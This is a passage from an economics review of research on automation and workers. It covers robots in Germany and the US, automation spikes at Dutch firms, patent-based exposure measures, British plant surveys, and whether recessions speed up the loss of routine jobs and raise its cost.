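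The two studies also cover different years. When Dauth and colleagues ended their analysis in 2007, as the American study did, the fall in German manufacturing employment shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 percent per robot, which is well within the margin of error. The contrast between the studies is therefore larger when both end in the same year. The smaller estimate also means that most of the German loss came during or after the global recession. Employers may have waited for a slump to cut jobs that robots had already made unnecessary, or the robots may have taken time to affect employment.

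### Career paths and junior tasks

Robots can also harm people who keep their jobs, by making promotion less likely. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used more than 18 million American résumés to estimate how often people moved from each occupation to others. It combined these rates with local wages to calculate a "career value", the lifetime earnings that someone in a given occupation and place can expect. A job that often leads to management has a higher career value than one with the same pay and no prospect of promotion.

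In the United States, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two thirds of this loss came from lower wages and one third from worse chances of moving up. German workers who stayed at their plants more often moved into better-paid occupations, so robots may have closed off careers in the United States while employers in Germany opened new ones. However, the two studies measure different things, since the American figures describe prospects across a local area, including for people whose employers had no robots.

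Workers with six to 20 years of experience lost the most in Petrova and colleagues' data, and those with less experience lost less. This need not conflict with the German results for entrants. A young person who never gets a factory job has a résumé that lists some other occupation, so the lost opening does not count against the factory occupation's career value.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) estimate in *Immiserizing Automation* that robots could do 21 percent of the tasks in occupations that require little experience, but only 6 percent in those that require a lot. In their theory, automating junior tasks lowers starting pay and raises the pay of experienced workers, who become scarcer relative to the work that robots now support. Because the career pays off later, fewer people enter it. Workers who are already senior gain because they get the higher pay without having started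 on the lower wage.

They tested this on American industries by measuring how concentrated each industry's 1980 robot exposure was among its younger workers. Among industries with the same overall exposure, those where it was one standard deviation more concentrated among the young had about 10 percent less employment in later decades. Their workforces also aged, and pay rose more steeply over a career.

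This matches the German pattern, in which existing workers kept their jobs but fewer new workers entered, though the reason may differ. The German figures cannot show whether employers offered fewer apprenticeships or fewer young people wanted them. Asriyan and colleagues also did not adjust for imports, which may have hurt the same industries, and they measured what robots could do, not how many each industry installed.

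### What the manufacturing label stands for

In the average German region, manufacturing lost almost 10 percent of its jobs between 1994 and 2014. Multiplying the average exposure to robots by their estimated effect gives a loss of about 2 percent. Someone could have correctly predicted job losses from knowing that an industry was in manufacturing, but this estimate suggests that most of those losses had causes other than robots. The estimate is rough, because comparing regions misses any effect that all of them shared.

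Between 1984 and 1994, manufacturing employment in West Germany grew somewhat faster in the regions that later had more robots, so a prior decline does not explain the German results. Adjusting for this earlier growth left the estimated loss in manufacturing at 0.46 percent per robot. The estimated gain in services fell from 0.68 to 0.54 percent, so part of that gain may have already been under way.

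Acemoglu and Restrepo ran similar checks for the United States. Exposure to robots had no clear relationship with an area's employment growth between 1970 and 1990. Adjusting for each area's dependence on industries that were declining in those years changed the estimated effect on the employment rate only from −0.45 to −0.41 points. They also found no sign that the industries that later adopted many robots had been on a different employment trend earlier.

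In American manufacturing, output grew fastest in cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products, which also adopted the most robots. Textiles, paper and printing adopted few robots and declined steeply because of imports and digital media. Without an adjustment for these declining industries, the estimated job losses from robots are about 30 percent smaller, because areas with few robots were losing jobs for other reasons. An industry's past decline would have been a poor predictor of which industries would adopt robots, even though displaced workers within Swedish manufacturing lost most in declining industries.

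The dominance of car making is a harder problem. In the United States, an area's share of jobs in the car industry explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots, so anything else that happened to car towns could look like an effect of robots. This is less of a concern because Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses of similar size from robots in other industries. The German estimate for other industries is also similar, at −0.47 percent, but its standard error is 0.54, so on its own it is weak evidence that robots outside car making reduced factory jobs.

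The label may partly reflect low churn. Workers in the more exposed German industries had been in their jobs longer and worked at much larger plants. Dauth and colleagues adjusted for both but did not measure churn itself. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 1978, later robot exposure had no clear relationship with time spent at the original employer, so the extra job stability after 1994 does not seem to be a long-standing feature of car plants.

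Even a low-churn plant can shrink by attrition if a technology spreads slowly enough. If three workers leave a plant of 100 every year, it can cut ten jobs over 20 years by filling only 50 of its 60 vacancies. The loss then falls on would-be entrants instead of incumbents.

The label may also stand for high wage premia. Helm and colleagues found that low-wage German workers lost these premia after factory layoffs. Workers who stay at a robot-using plant can keep the premium, but young people who start in services never receive it. Measuring their loss would require comparing the later pay of young people from more and less exposed regions, and the existing estimates cover only average wages in each sector.

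## Automating firms in the Netherlands and patents in the United States

Dauth and colleagues assigned every German worker in an industry the same exposure to robots, so they could not show what happens to people when their own employer automates. Two other studies measure the shock more precisely and follow individual workers in services as well as manufacturing. One uses Dutch firms' accounts to identify the year in which each firm automated, and the other matches the text of American patents to the tasks in each job. Both find losses across much of the economy, so industry seems a weaker predictor here than it was for closures in Sweden.

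### Dating automation from firms' accounts

In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which Statistics Netherlands asks firms an unusual question, how much they pay outside specialists for automation. The spending covers technologies such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, though the data do not show which ones a firm bought. About 35,600 private firms outside finance had at least three years of data between 2000 and 2016, and together they employed around five million people a year.

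Most firms spend little on automation in a normal year and a lot in one particular year. In a draft with the same title, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) define a spike as a year in which

automation costs / average yearly total costs ≥ 3 × the firm's average share in other years

A firm that normally spends 0.4 percent of its costs on automation would have a spike if it spent 1.2 percent. In the draft, 29 percent of firms had at least one spike, and four fifths of those had only one.

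Firms with a spike were already different from the rest, since their employment grew about 2 percent a year faster. Comparing their workers with those at firms that never had a spike would therefore confuse the effect of automation with that of working for a growing firm. Bessen and his co-authors instead compared them with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. For example, someone whose employer automated in 2005 might be matched with someone in the same sector, with similar earnings, whose employer automated in 2011.

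The draft follows about 100,000 workers at 2,417 firms that automated between 2003 and 2011, and about 918,000 comparison workers. All of them had worked for their firm for at least three years.

The comparison is fair only if nothing else affecting workers coincides with the spike. Firms' observable characteristics barely predicted when they would automate, which is reassuring. The results also held without firms that had merged, split or restructured. The losses were somewhat smaller without firms that had recently hired a new top earner, so some of the harm may come from new managers who change several things at once.

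### What incumbents and recent hires lost

In the published version, incumbents lost 9 percent of one year's earnings over five years. The draft puts the total at 10 percent, or about €4,000, with annual losses rising from 1 percent in the year of the spike to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and finally 3 percent. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss.

Incumbents also left their employers more often. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of those still at an automating firm left, against 8.8 percent in the comparison group. The data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations. Early retirement rose by 0.3 percentage points from a base of 1.7 percent.

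Bessen and colleagues attribute the lost earnings to fewer days of work, because they found no clear change in daily wages. The draft's figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. Incumbents spent about 13 extra days out of work over the five years, which at the average daily wage of €149 comes to a little over €1,900, or about half of the loss. A 1 percent fall in daily pay over the same period would account for most of the rest, and the study may not be precise enough to detect a change that small.

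People who had been at the firm for less than three years did not lose earnings on average, and they were no more likely to leave or to be out of work. They may have adapted more easily because they had fewer skills specific to the firm's old methods. But employers may also have hired some of them in preparation for automating, in which case their outcomes are weak evidence of how an ordinary new worker would fare.

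If the result holds for ordinary new workers, churn could predict losses in another way. An industry with high turnover has fewer long-serving workers, so the same technology would hurt a smaller share of its staff.

People who would otherwise have been hired may have done worse than either group. Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025), a summary of the published study, reports that employment fell by about 20 percent within four years at firms with fewer than 500 workers, with no clear fall at larger ones. Too few extra incumbents seem to have left to explain the drop, so the smaller firms probably also hired fewer people. *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, another study of Dutch automation spikes, found that hiring fell.

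Bessen and colleagues applied the same method to years in which firms spent at least three times their usual amount per worker on computers, and found no loss of earnings and no increase in departures among incumbents. Sudden, large investment in new equipment therefore does not always hurt incumbents.

### Differences between sectors

The draft compares the average yearly loss in eight broad sectors. Each figure in the second column of the table is the manufacturing figure plus that sector's estimated difference.

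| Sector of the worker's firm | Effect on yearly earnings | Difference from manufacturing, in points | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | −4.02% | −2.20 | 1.46 |
| Professional, scientific and technical | −2.15% | −0.33 | 1.88 |
| Manufacturing | −1.82% | – | – |
| Information and communication | −1.53% | +0.29 | 1.62 |
| Transport and storage | −1.33% | +0.49 | 1.80 |
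| Administrative and support | −0.94% | +0.88 | 1.95 |
| Construction | −0.81% | +1.01 | 1.75 |
| Hotels and restaurants | +2.71% | +4.53 | 2.54 |

No sector differs from manufacturing at the 5 percent significance level. Hotels and restaurants, which employed just 2 percent of the incumbents, come closest, but differ only at the 10 percent level. High churn may have protected their workers, or the workers may have lost nothing because these firms automated very little, spending only €245 per worker on automation compared with €1,076 in manufacturing.

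Bessen and colleagues conclude that the losses are pervasive across sectors. The estimates support this insofar as manufacturing does not drive the result, since the largest loss is in wholesale and retail. But they do not show that the losses are equal. Given the standard errors, a difference between sectors would have to be about 3 to 5 percentage points to be statistically detectable. The average loss was only about 2 percent a year, so a sector whose workers lost nothing could be statistically indistinguishable from manufacturing.

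The sectors are also too broad to test most of the industry measures. Wholesale and retail, for example, can include both a fast-growing web shop and a declining department store chain. The study does not sort industries by employment trend, churn or cyclicality, so it provides evidence only about the manufacturing label.

Evidence on firms supports the same conclusion. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that employment growth slowed markedly around an automation spike, with a similar pattern inside and outside manufacturing.

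Some other characteristics predicted losses a little better. In the draft, workers aged 50 and over lost about 3 percent a year. The published version finds larger losses for older workers, workers with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms. The type of employer also seems to matter. The later research on Dutch automation spikes found that automation raised the share of incumbents who had left by 24 percentage points at multinationals and 11 points at domestic firms. In the full paper, *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, about a third of the comparison workers for the multinationals had also left. Differences in industry did not explain the gap between multinationals and domestic firms.

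### Automation compared with a closure

After a Swedish closure, the loss shrank from 24 percent in the first year to 8 percent after ten years, whereas the Dutch loss began at 1 percent and was still growing after five years. Another version of the Dutch study, *Automatic Reaction* (2023), also compares its results with research on mass layoffs and concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers, and more gradually.

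But the Dutch average includes the many incumbents who kept their jobs. Suppose automation leads one incumbent in ten to leave and has no effect on the other nine. An average loss of 3 percent then means a 30 percent loss for each one who leaves, which is as large as the loss from a closure.

The losses may be less concentrated than this, since some of those who leave go to better jobs and some who stay may lose pay. Workers usually earn lower daily wages after a mass layoff, including in the Netherlands, but the automation study found no clear fall in daily wages. People who leave gradually may find work more easily than those who start looking on the same day as hundreds of colleagues.

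### Matching patents to job tasks

A firm's spending shows when it automated but not whose work the technology could do. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to measure this for American workers in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised 2025). They distinguish labour-saving technology, which takes over a worker's tasks, from labour-augmenting technology, which helps the worker do them.

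Kogan and colleagues took descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and asked GPT-4, a language model, whether each task was routine, meaning that someone could write down explicit rules for doing it. GPT-4 classed 62 percent of the tasks as routine. The researchers assumed that technology related to routine tasks saves labour and technology related to other tasks augments it.

Next, they looked for important inventions. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was in the top tenth for a combined score of novelty and influence, meaning that its text differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. They then measured how closely the words of each breakthrough patent matched the descriptions of each occupation's routine and non-routine tasks, and ignored all but the closest fifth of matches. For labour-saving technology, the result is

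exposure = routine share of the occupation's tasks × log(1 + total similarity to breakthrough patents)

The total includes only patents that firms in the worker's own industry received that year. Exposure to labour-augmenting technology uses the same formula, but with non-routine tasks.

A patent for processing transactions in medical savings accounts, for example, closely matches the routine tasks of insurance claims clerks, so it counts as labour-saving for them. A system for estimating construction costs matches the non-routine tasks of architects, so it counts as labour-augmenting. A patent for copying DNA sequences counts as labour-augmenting for biochemists but labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

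The measure is imperfect because firms may adopt an invention years before or after the patent, and an industry may use inventions that it did not patent. Kogan and colleagues got similar results when they also assigned patents to the industries that buy from the inventor's industry.

The two kinds of technology are also hard to separate. According to slides on the study by Kogan and colleagues, GPT-4 classified only 15 percent of tasks as clearly non-routine and 22 percent as mixed, and the researchers counted the mixed tasks as non-routine. Some of the technology they call labour-augmenting may therefore replace part of the work.

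### Who loses from each kind of technology

Kogan and colleagues linked these measures to about 2.8 million yearly observations from social security earnings records, covering workers aged 25 to 55 from 1981 to 2016. They compared workers of the same age and similar past earnings who were in the same industry but different occupations, or in the same occupation but different industries. They measured total pay and employment using census data on each combination of occupation and industry.

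The table shows the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, after ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Average pay in the occupation and industry, after ten years | −0.7% to −1.7% | No clear change |
| Incumbents' earnings over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
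| Entrants' earnings relative to similar incumbents' earlier earnings | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Labour-saving technology reduced employment by 2.7 to 3.9 percent over ten years. Over five years, incumbents lost a total of 11 to 15 percent of one year's pay, close to the Dutch estimate, although the shocks differ in size. Average pay fell much less than incumbents' own earnings, probably because the lowest-paid workers were the most likely to leave, which raised the average.

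Labour-augmenting technology raised total pay mainly by creating jobs, but people already in the occupations it affected earned slightly less, while newcomers earned more. This is probably because new tools require new skills. An architect who has spent 20 years mastering one method loses some of that advantage when a better method arrives, while a newcomer can learn the better method from the start. The evidence on newcomers is weaker because it rests on about 57,500 observations and people choose which industries to enter.

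The losses of older and better-paid incumbents fit this explanation. Labour-augmenting technology had no effect on workers aged 25 to 35 but lowered the earnings of those over 35. It also had no effect on workers who earned less than most others in the same occupation and industry, but the earnings of the best-paid 5 percent fell by 4.6 percent. Their high pay presumably came partly from their skill in the old technique.

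The losses from labour-saving technology were much harder to predict. They were about the same for young and old workers, for high and low earners within an occupation, and for people with and without a degree. They also appeared in manufacturing and services, and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs. The clearest exception was occupations that depend on dealing with people, where neither kind of technology had much effect on earnings.

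This differs from the Dutch results and from the Swedish closures, where older workers lost more. One possible reason is that Kogan and colleagues excluded people over 55, who often find it hardest to get another job. They also required workers to be strongly attached to the labour market.

Labour-saving technology raised the chance of losing a job by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. Kogan and colleagues estimate that this increase accounts for roughly half of the average fall in earnings. Their records do not include the reasons for job changes, so they counted people as having lost a job if they changed employers and their earnings growth was in the bottom fifth that year. Defining job loss partly by falling earnings ensures that it accounts for much of the fall, so the true share could be lower.

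Kogan and colleagues did not test whether the losses were smaller in industries that had been growing or had high churn. Their main comparisons also remove everything that workers in the same industry and year have in common, so they would not show any protection that a growing industry gave equally to all its workers.

### Gains for others in the same industry

Kogan and colleagues looked for industry-wide effects by comparing workers in the same occupation and broad sector but in different detailed industries. Productivity grew about 6 percentage points more over five years in industries where average exposure to both kinds of technology was one standard deviation higher. Workers' earnings in those industries were about 2.5 percent higher over the same period, after adjusting for each person's own exposure. A new technology therefore seems to help people whose industry uses it but whose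 own tasks it does not affect.

These gains are less certain than the direct losses, because an industry with booming sales might both patent more and pay more. As a check, Kogan and colleagues used only the innovation they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other technical fields, and found a similar gain of 2.6 percent. This result is consistent with Autor and Salomons's finding that productivity growth reduces employment in the industry where it occurs, because an industry can employ fewer people while paying its existing workers more.

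The evidence on employment is more positive for British factories. *Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025), a University of Warwick working paper, uses a survey of manufacturing plants from 2005 to 2023. The survey records whether each plant had industrial robots and whether it had computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and drill parts to a programmed design. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the four years after a plant first adopted the machine tools, and by about 8 percent after it first adopted robots, compared with other plants in the same industry.

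Baksy and colleagues found that employment rose at competing plants too, even though the adopters could have taken business and jobs from them. (One sentence in their literature review calls this spillover negative, which seems to be a mistake.) Employment also rose across industries in which the share of people working at automated plants had jumped, although whether this result is statistically significant depends on how large an increase counts as a jump.

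Lower costs at one plant might help its competitors if it sells them cheaper parts or if they learn from its methods. But rising demand could produce the same pattern, because plants with full order books buy equipment and hire people at the same time. The finding for competitors is therefore weak evidence that automation created their jobs.

The increase at the adopting plants also seems to conflict with the fall in employment at smaller Dutch firms. Much of the difference may come from the choice of comparison group. Baksy and colleagues compared adopters with plants that did not adopt, and in the Netherlands automating firms generally grew about 2 percent a year faster than others. Over four years, that is about 8 percent, as much as the whole British effect. However, Baksy and colleagues found similar employment trends before adoption, which counts against this explanation. The technologies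 also differ.

Even if the number of jobs grew, the same people may not have held them. When plants that already had computer-controlled machine tools bought more of them, total employment rose but the share of production workers fell. The survey counts jobs at each plant but does not track the workers who left.

### The chance of losing a job and the cost of losing it

Industry conditions predicted losses after Swedish closures much more clearly than the sector predicted them in the Dutch or American data. This may be because the studies measure different things. A worker's expected loss from automation is roughly

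expected loss = chance of losing the job because of automation × cost of losing it

Everyone in a closing workplace loses their job, so the Swedish study measures only how much job loss harms workers, which the industry's employment trend helped to predict. The chance of losing a job depends more on which tasks the technology can do and what the employer decides than on the industry. An insurance clerk and a machine operator work in very different industries, but both can do routine work that a new technology takes over.

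A large difference between industries in displaced workers' losses would also be hard to detect in a study of automation. If automation displaced only one worker in ten, the Swedish losses of 32 percent in the worst quarter of industries and 17 percent in the best would average 3.2 and 1.7 percent across all workers. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 1.5, and the Dutch study could not reliably detect differences between sectors of less than about 3 points. Its results are therefore compatible with industry mattering as much for people displaced by automation as it did for those in the Swedish closures.

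A better test would follow only workers who lost their jobs after their firm automated, and compare those from growing industries with those from shrinking ones. Until someone does this, the evidence better supports using an industry's employment trend to predict how much a lost job will cost a worker than to predict who will lose one.

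## Routine jobs in recessions

The Dutch and American studies pool good years and bad ones, so they don't show whether a technology displaces more people when the economy is weak. Many economists think it does. They argue that when business is good, employers put off the job cuts that a new machine makes possible, and then make them in a recession. If they are right, an industry's cyclicality (how strongly its employment responds when total employment rises or falls) might help predict when people lose their jobs to a technology and how much the loss hurts them.

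It is hard to test whether automation causes the loss of routine jobs in recessions. Industries with many routine jobs tend to grow slowly and to lose jobs in any recession, so a recession without any new technology can look much like a burst of automation.

### Jobs that did not come back

Jaimovich and Siu (2012) made the best-known case in *The Trend Is the Cycle*. They used American household surveys going back to the 1960s to track employment, relative to the population, in three groups of occupations. The first group was routine occupations, including clerks, sales staff, machine operators, builders and drivers. The second was managers and professionals, and the third was service workers such as cleaners and waiters.

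Routine employment recovered after the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, but not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09. Of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s, 92 percent disappeared within a 12-month window of an official recession. Between recessions, routine employment was roughly flat.

Jaimovich and Siu also calculated that if routine jobs had bounced back after the later recessions as they had after the earlier ones, total employment would have recovered soon after output did. The "jobless recoveries" of 1991 and 2001 therefore occurred mostly because routine jobs did not return.

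The timing, though striking, doesn't show that employers automated faster in recessions. The groups are also very broad. A car salesman and a typist both count as routine, although technology has affected their jobs very differently.

### Why a slump might be a good time to restructure

The usual explanation is that reorganising work disrupts production, so firms lose less by doing it when they have little to produce. Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, applied this argument to AI in a note quoted in Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* (2025). He wrote that if automation requires a costly adaptation, the cost falls in recessions because firms give up less by not producing.

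Suppose a plant can buy equipment for $1 million that will save $1.5 million in wages over its life, but must close for two months to install it. In good times the plant earns $400,000 a month, so closing costs $800,000 and the project loses $300,000. In a slump the plant earns only $100,000 a month, so closing costs $200,000 and the project makes $300,000. The owner therefore automates only in the slump, even though the technology and wages are the same.

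Firms usually cut investment in recessions, when cash is short and future sales are uncertain, but layoffs may come in a later year than the equipment that makes them possible. A firm may install a machine in good times and, because sales are growing, keep the workers it no longer needs, then dismiss them when orders fall. Most of the German factory jobs that robots eliminated disappeared during or after the global recession, which fits this sequence. Firms can also rely less on attrition to reduce staff in a slump, because fewer workers quit.

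If the slump makes automation profitable, a longer expansion would have saved some jobs for years. If it only triggers layoffs that employers had postponed, the jobs were already at risk, and a count of layoffs during the expansion would have understated that risk.

### Job advertisements after the Great Recession

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for direct signs of restructuring in job advertisements. They used advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, taken from a database that covers nearly all American vacancies posted online, and compared metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard. They measured the recession's severity in each area by predicting job losses from the area's mix of industries, which keeps purely local events, such as the failure of one large employer, from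 driving the result.

Employers raised their requirements more in the hard-hit areas. In the 2016 working paper, advertisements there became about 5 percentage points more likely to list a given level of education or experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to list analytical or computer skills. Hershbein and Kahn found these increases within occupations, so they did not just reflect a change in which occupations were advertised. The increases came partly from existing firms raising their requirements and partly from newer firms replacing older ones.

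Employers may have raised skill requirements in the recession simply because they had more applicants. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) found that requirements fell as the American labour market improved after 2010, which suggests that some of the earlier increase had this cause.

Hershbein and Kahn give three reasons to doubt that a glut of applicants explains the gap between hard-hit and other areas. The gap lasted until at least the end of 2015, long after the worst of the unemployment. It was larger where firms had invested more in capital. It was also greatest in routine office occupations, where wages rose relative to other jobs, although a glut of applicants should have pushed them down.

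The wage evidence seems the most persuasive of these, since a firm that pays more for a clerk probably wants a different kind of clerk. But the data include only one year of advertisements from before the recession, so they cannot show whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that later suffered most.

The increase was also larger in the non-traded sector (businesses that mostly serve local customers), so looking only at manufacturing would miss much of the restructuring that happens in a recession. But job advertisements describe the workers employers want next, and don't show who lost a job or whether the new requirements kept those people from being hired.

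### The same recessions in other countries

If technology explains why American jobs stopped returning after recessions, something similar should have happened in other rich countries, whose firms could buy the same machines. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this using data on 28 industries in 17 countries, covering 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011.

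They found that output recovered more slowly after the more recent recessions, but employment did not. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not have slower job recoveries than before, and middle-skill employment did not recover more slowly either.

The United States does stand out. Graetz and Michaels report that American employment grew by an average of more than 5 percentage points in the first two years of recoveries in the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than 1 point in recoveries since the 1990s. According to a summary by IZA, a German institute for labour economics, they suggest that American firms may have adopted technology differently, or that American institutions may have changed, for instance because weaker unions made it easier to replace workers in a slump. The German robot study gave some support to the institutional explanation, but its comparison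 of more and less unionised regions was too imprecise to be conclusive.

This is strong evidence against a general law that modern technology produces jobless recoveries. It is weaker evidence against the idea that employers shed routine workers in recessions, because Graetz and Michaels studied the recoveries that followed. An industry could dismiss its clerks in a recession, hire technicians in the recovery, and still regain its total employment at the usual pace. Their result for middle-skill workers makes that less likely, but middle-skill and routine workers are not quite the same group.

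Another objection comes from Foote and Ryan (2014), *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*. Using quarterly data they built on American employment by skill, they found that middle-skill jobs had traditionally been more cyclical than others, partly because they are concentrated in volatile industries. Their middle-skill group consists of clerical, construction, manufacturing and retail occupations, much like the routine group of Jaimovich and Siu.

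Construction workers lose jobs in recessions because people buy fewer houses, and this was true long before computers were a concern. Routine job losses are therefore concentrated in recessions partly because of the industries that employ routine workers. This does not explain why the jobs stopped coming back. Foote and Ryan found that unemployed middle-skill workers had few attractive or feasible options in other kinds of work, and they link the shrinking supply of middle-skill jobs to the long fall in the share of American men who work or look for work.

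### How a plain recession imitates a shift between industries

Economists had argued over a similar problem in the 1980s. Lilien (1982), in *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment*, noticed that American industries' growth rates were further apart in years of high unemployment. He measured the spread with an index:

dispersion = square root of the sum over industries of [share of employment × (industry growth − total growth)²]

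He thought demand had moved from some industries to others, and that unemployment rose because workers take time to follow. On this reading, most of the swings in unemployment during the 1970s came from unusually large shifts between industries rather than from weak spending across the economy.

Abraham and Katz (1986) replied in *Cyclical Unemployment* that an ordinary recession can widen the spread on its own if slow-growing industries are also the most cyclical, as they were in the American data.

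An economy with two industries of equal size shows why. Each follows the equation used earlier to define cyclicality:

factory growth = −2% + 1.5 × total employment growth

service growth = +2% + 0.5 × total employment growth

The first number in each equation is the industry's underlying drift relative to the economy, and the second is its cyclicality. Both are fixed, which amounts to assuming that no new technology arrives and tastes stay the same.

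| Type of year | Total employment | Factories | Services | Lilien's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | +4% | +4% | +4% | 0 |
| Ordinary | +2% | +1% | +3% | 1 |
| Recession | −2% | −5% | +1% | 3 |

In a recession, the index triples compared with an ordinary year, even though work is still drifting from factories to services at the same 4 points a year. The drift was hidden during the boom and becomes visible when factories collapse while services still hire. An observer might well conclude, wrongly, that the shift had suddenly begun.

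The pattern depends on which industry is more cyclical. If factories had a slope of 0.5 and services a slope of 1.5, factories would shrink by 3 percent in the recession and services by 1 percent. The index would fall from 3 in an ordinary year to 1.

Abraham and Katz proposed using job vacancies to tell the explanations apart. If demand has moved between industries, vacancies should be high when the spread is wide, because growing industries should have many unfilled jobs while shrinking ones lay people off. If spending has fallen everywhere, vacancies should be scarce. They measured vacancies by the volume of help-wanted advertising and found that it was low when the spread was wide, which favours the explanation that spending fell everywhere.

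The example also bears on Jaimovich and Siu's 92 percent. Suppose a decade has eight ordinary years and two recession years. Factory jobs grow 1 percent in each ordinary year and shrink 5 percent in each recession year, for a net loss of about 2 percent, ignoring compounding. They fall only in the recession years, even though the downward drift is a constant 2 percent a year. The concentration of losses in recessions is therefore consistent with steady automation. Showing that recessions speed up automation would require evidence that the drift gets worse during them, and Hershbein and Kahn's data on job advertisements come closer to this than any count of jobs.

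### Two predictors that get confused

The employment trend has the same problem, because an industry's growth over ten years includes the effect of any recessions in that period. In the two-industry example, factories grow by about 10 percent in a decade of ordinary years and shrink by about 2 percent in a decade with two years of recession. Services grow by 30 percent in the ordinary decade and 26 percent in the one with the recession. The factories appear to be growing in one decade and declining in the other, although only the wider economy differs.

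A researcher who finds that displaced workers lose more in industries with falling employment may therefore be measuring an effect of cyclicality, and one who finds an effect of cyclicality may be measuring an effect of the trend. Athey and colleagues did not include cyclicality in their study of Swedish closures, so it could explain some of the trend's apparent effect there.

Separating an industry's long-run employment trend from its sensitivity to the business cycle requires many years of data, enough to estimate both together. It also requires some industries that decline steadily without much of a cycle, or that swing widely around a rising trend, as construction does when building is growing over the long run. If every slow-growing industry were also highly cyclical, researchers could not tell which property mattered, however careful their statistics.

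The confusion can also exaggerate a technology's effect. Suppose factories adopt a machine during a recession year, and their employment falls by 8 percent. It usually grows by 1 percent a year, so a simple comparison would attribute a loss of 9 percentage points to the machine. But if the recession, which cut total employment by 2 percent, would have cut factory employment by 5 percent anyway, the machine accounts for only 3 points.

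### Sorting industries into cyclical and structural

In *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?*, Groshen and Potter (2003) tried to identify permanent job losses with a simpler rule. They compared each American industry's job growth during a recession with its job growth in the recovery. They called the change cyclical if the industry lost jobs and then regained them, and structural if its employment kept moving in the same direction.

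In the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, about half of employees worked in industries that the rule classed as structural. In the 2001 recession, 79 percent did. Groshen and Potter concluded that many of the job losses were permanent, and that recovery was slow because employers had to create new jobs in other industries, which takes longer than recalling laid-off workers.

Aaronson, Rissman and Sullivan (2004) objected in *Can Sectoral Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* that a weak recovery alone can produce this result. In the example, if total employment grows by 4 percent after the recession, the factories also grow by 4 percent, and the rule classes them as cyclical. If total employment is flat, the factories lose another 2 percent, and the rule classes them as structural. The rule would class even an industry with no downward drift as structural if total employment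 were still falling, as it was in the United States until the middle of 2003, well over a year after the recession officially ended.

Groshen and Potter's rule is thus partly circular, because it uses the slow recovery to identify the structural change that supposedly slowed it. Using other measures of movement between industries, Aaronson and his co-authors found little sign that it had been unusually large. Some industries, such as American textiles and steel, never regained the jobs they lost. But the first year of a recovery is too early to distinguish such industries from those where demand is only temporarily low.

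### Losing a job in bad times

Timing matters to workers even if recessions don't change how many jobs a technology eventually removes. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer. They added up the men's lost earnings over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. The losses equaled 1.4 years of previous earnings for men displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years for those displaced when it was above 8 percent.

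In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found that displaced workers' losses in Germany also nearly doubled in downturns. Much of the lasting loss came from lower wages, because people who lost their jobs in a slump ended up at lower-paying firms. Differences in who lost their jobs explained little of the increase.

The Austrian evidence conflicts with this, since Gulyas and Pytka attributed nearly all of the recession gap to the kinds of workers and jobs affected. But the gap they found was only about a tenth of the average loss, so there was much less to explain. Austria may have had milder recessions in those years, or its labour market may work differently. The American and German losses were both about twice as large in bad times, so it would be rash to assume that the timing does no harm.

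These results suggest that high cyclicality makes displaced workers' outcomes worse on average, not only more variable, because cyclical industries displace more people in slumps. Suppose two industries have identical workers and technology, but one makes 80 of every 100 layoffs in bad times and the other makes 20. With the American figures, the average displaced worker loses about 2.5 years of earnings in the first industry and 1.7 in the second.

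There is less evidence on people displaced by technology in particular. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, looked for them in surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans over several decades. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that they picked out the occupations with the steepest technology-driven declines in each decade since 1980 and compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers. Over ten years, the first group's earnings grew 5 percentage points less.

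A recession widened the gap between the two groups by about three weeks of unemployment, and by 5 percentage points each in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force. A recession's general harm cannot explain this, since both groups lost their jobs in bad times, but the groups may have worked in industries that recovered at different speeds. Hershbein and Kahn suggest one reason why a slump might be worse for people whose skills a technology has replaced. When the change comes in bursts, many workers' skills become outdated at once, and they have to retrain and compete for jobs at the same time.

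### Goldman Sachs on AI and the next recession

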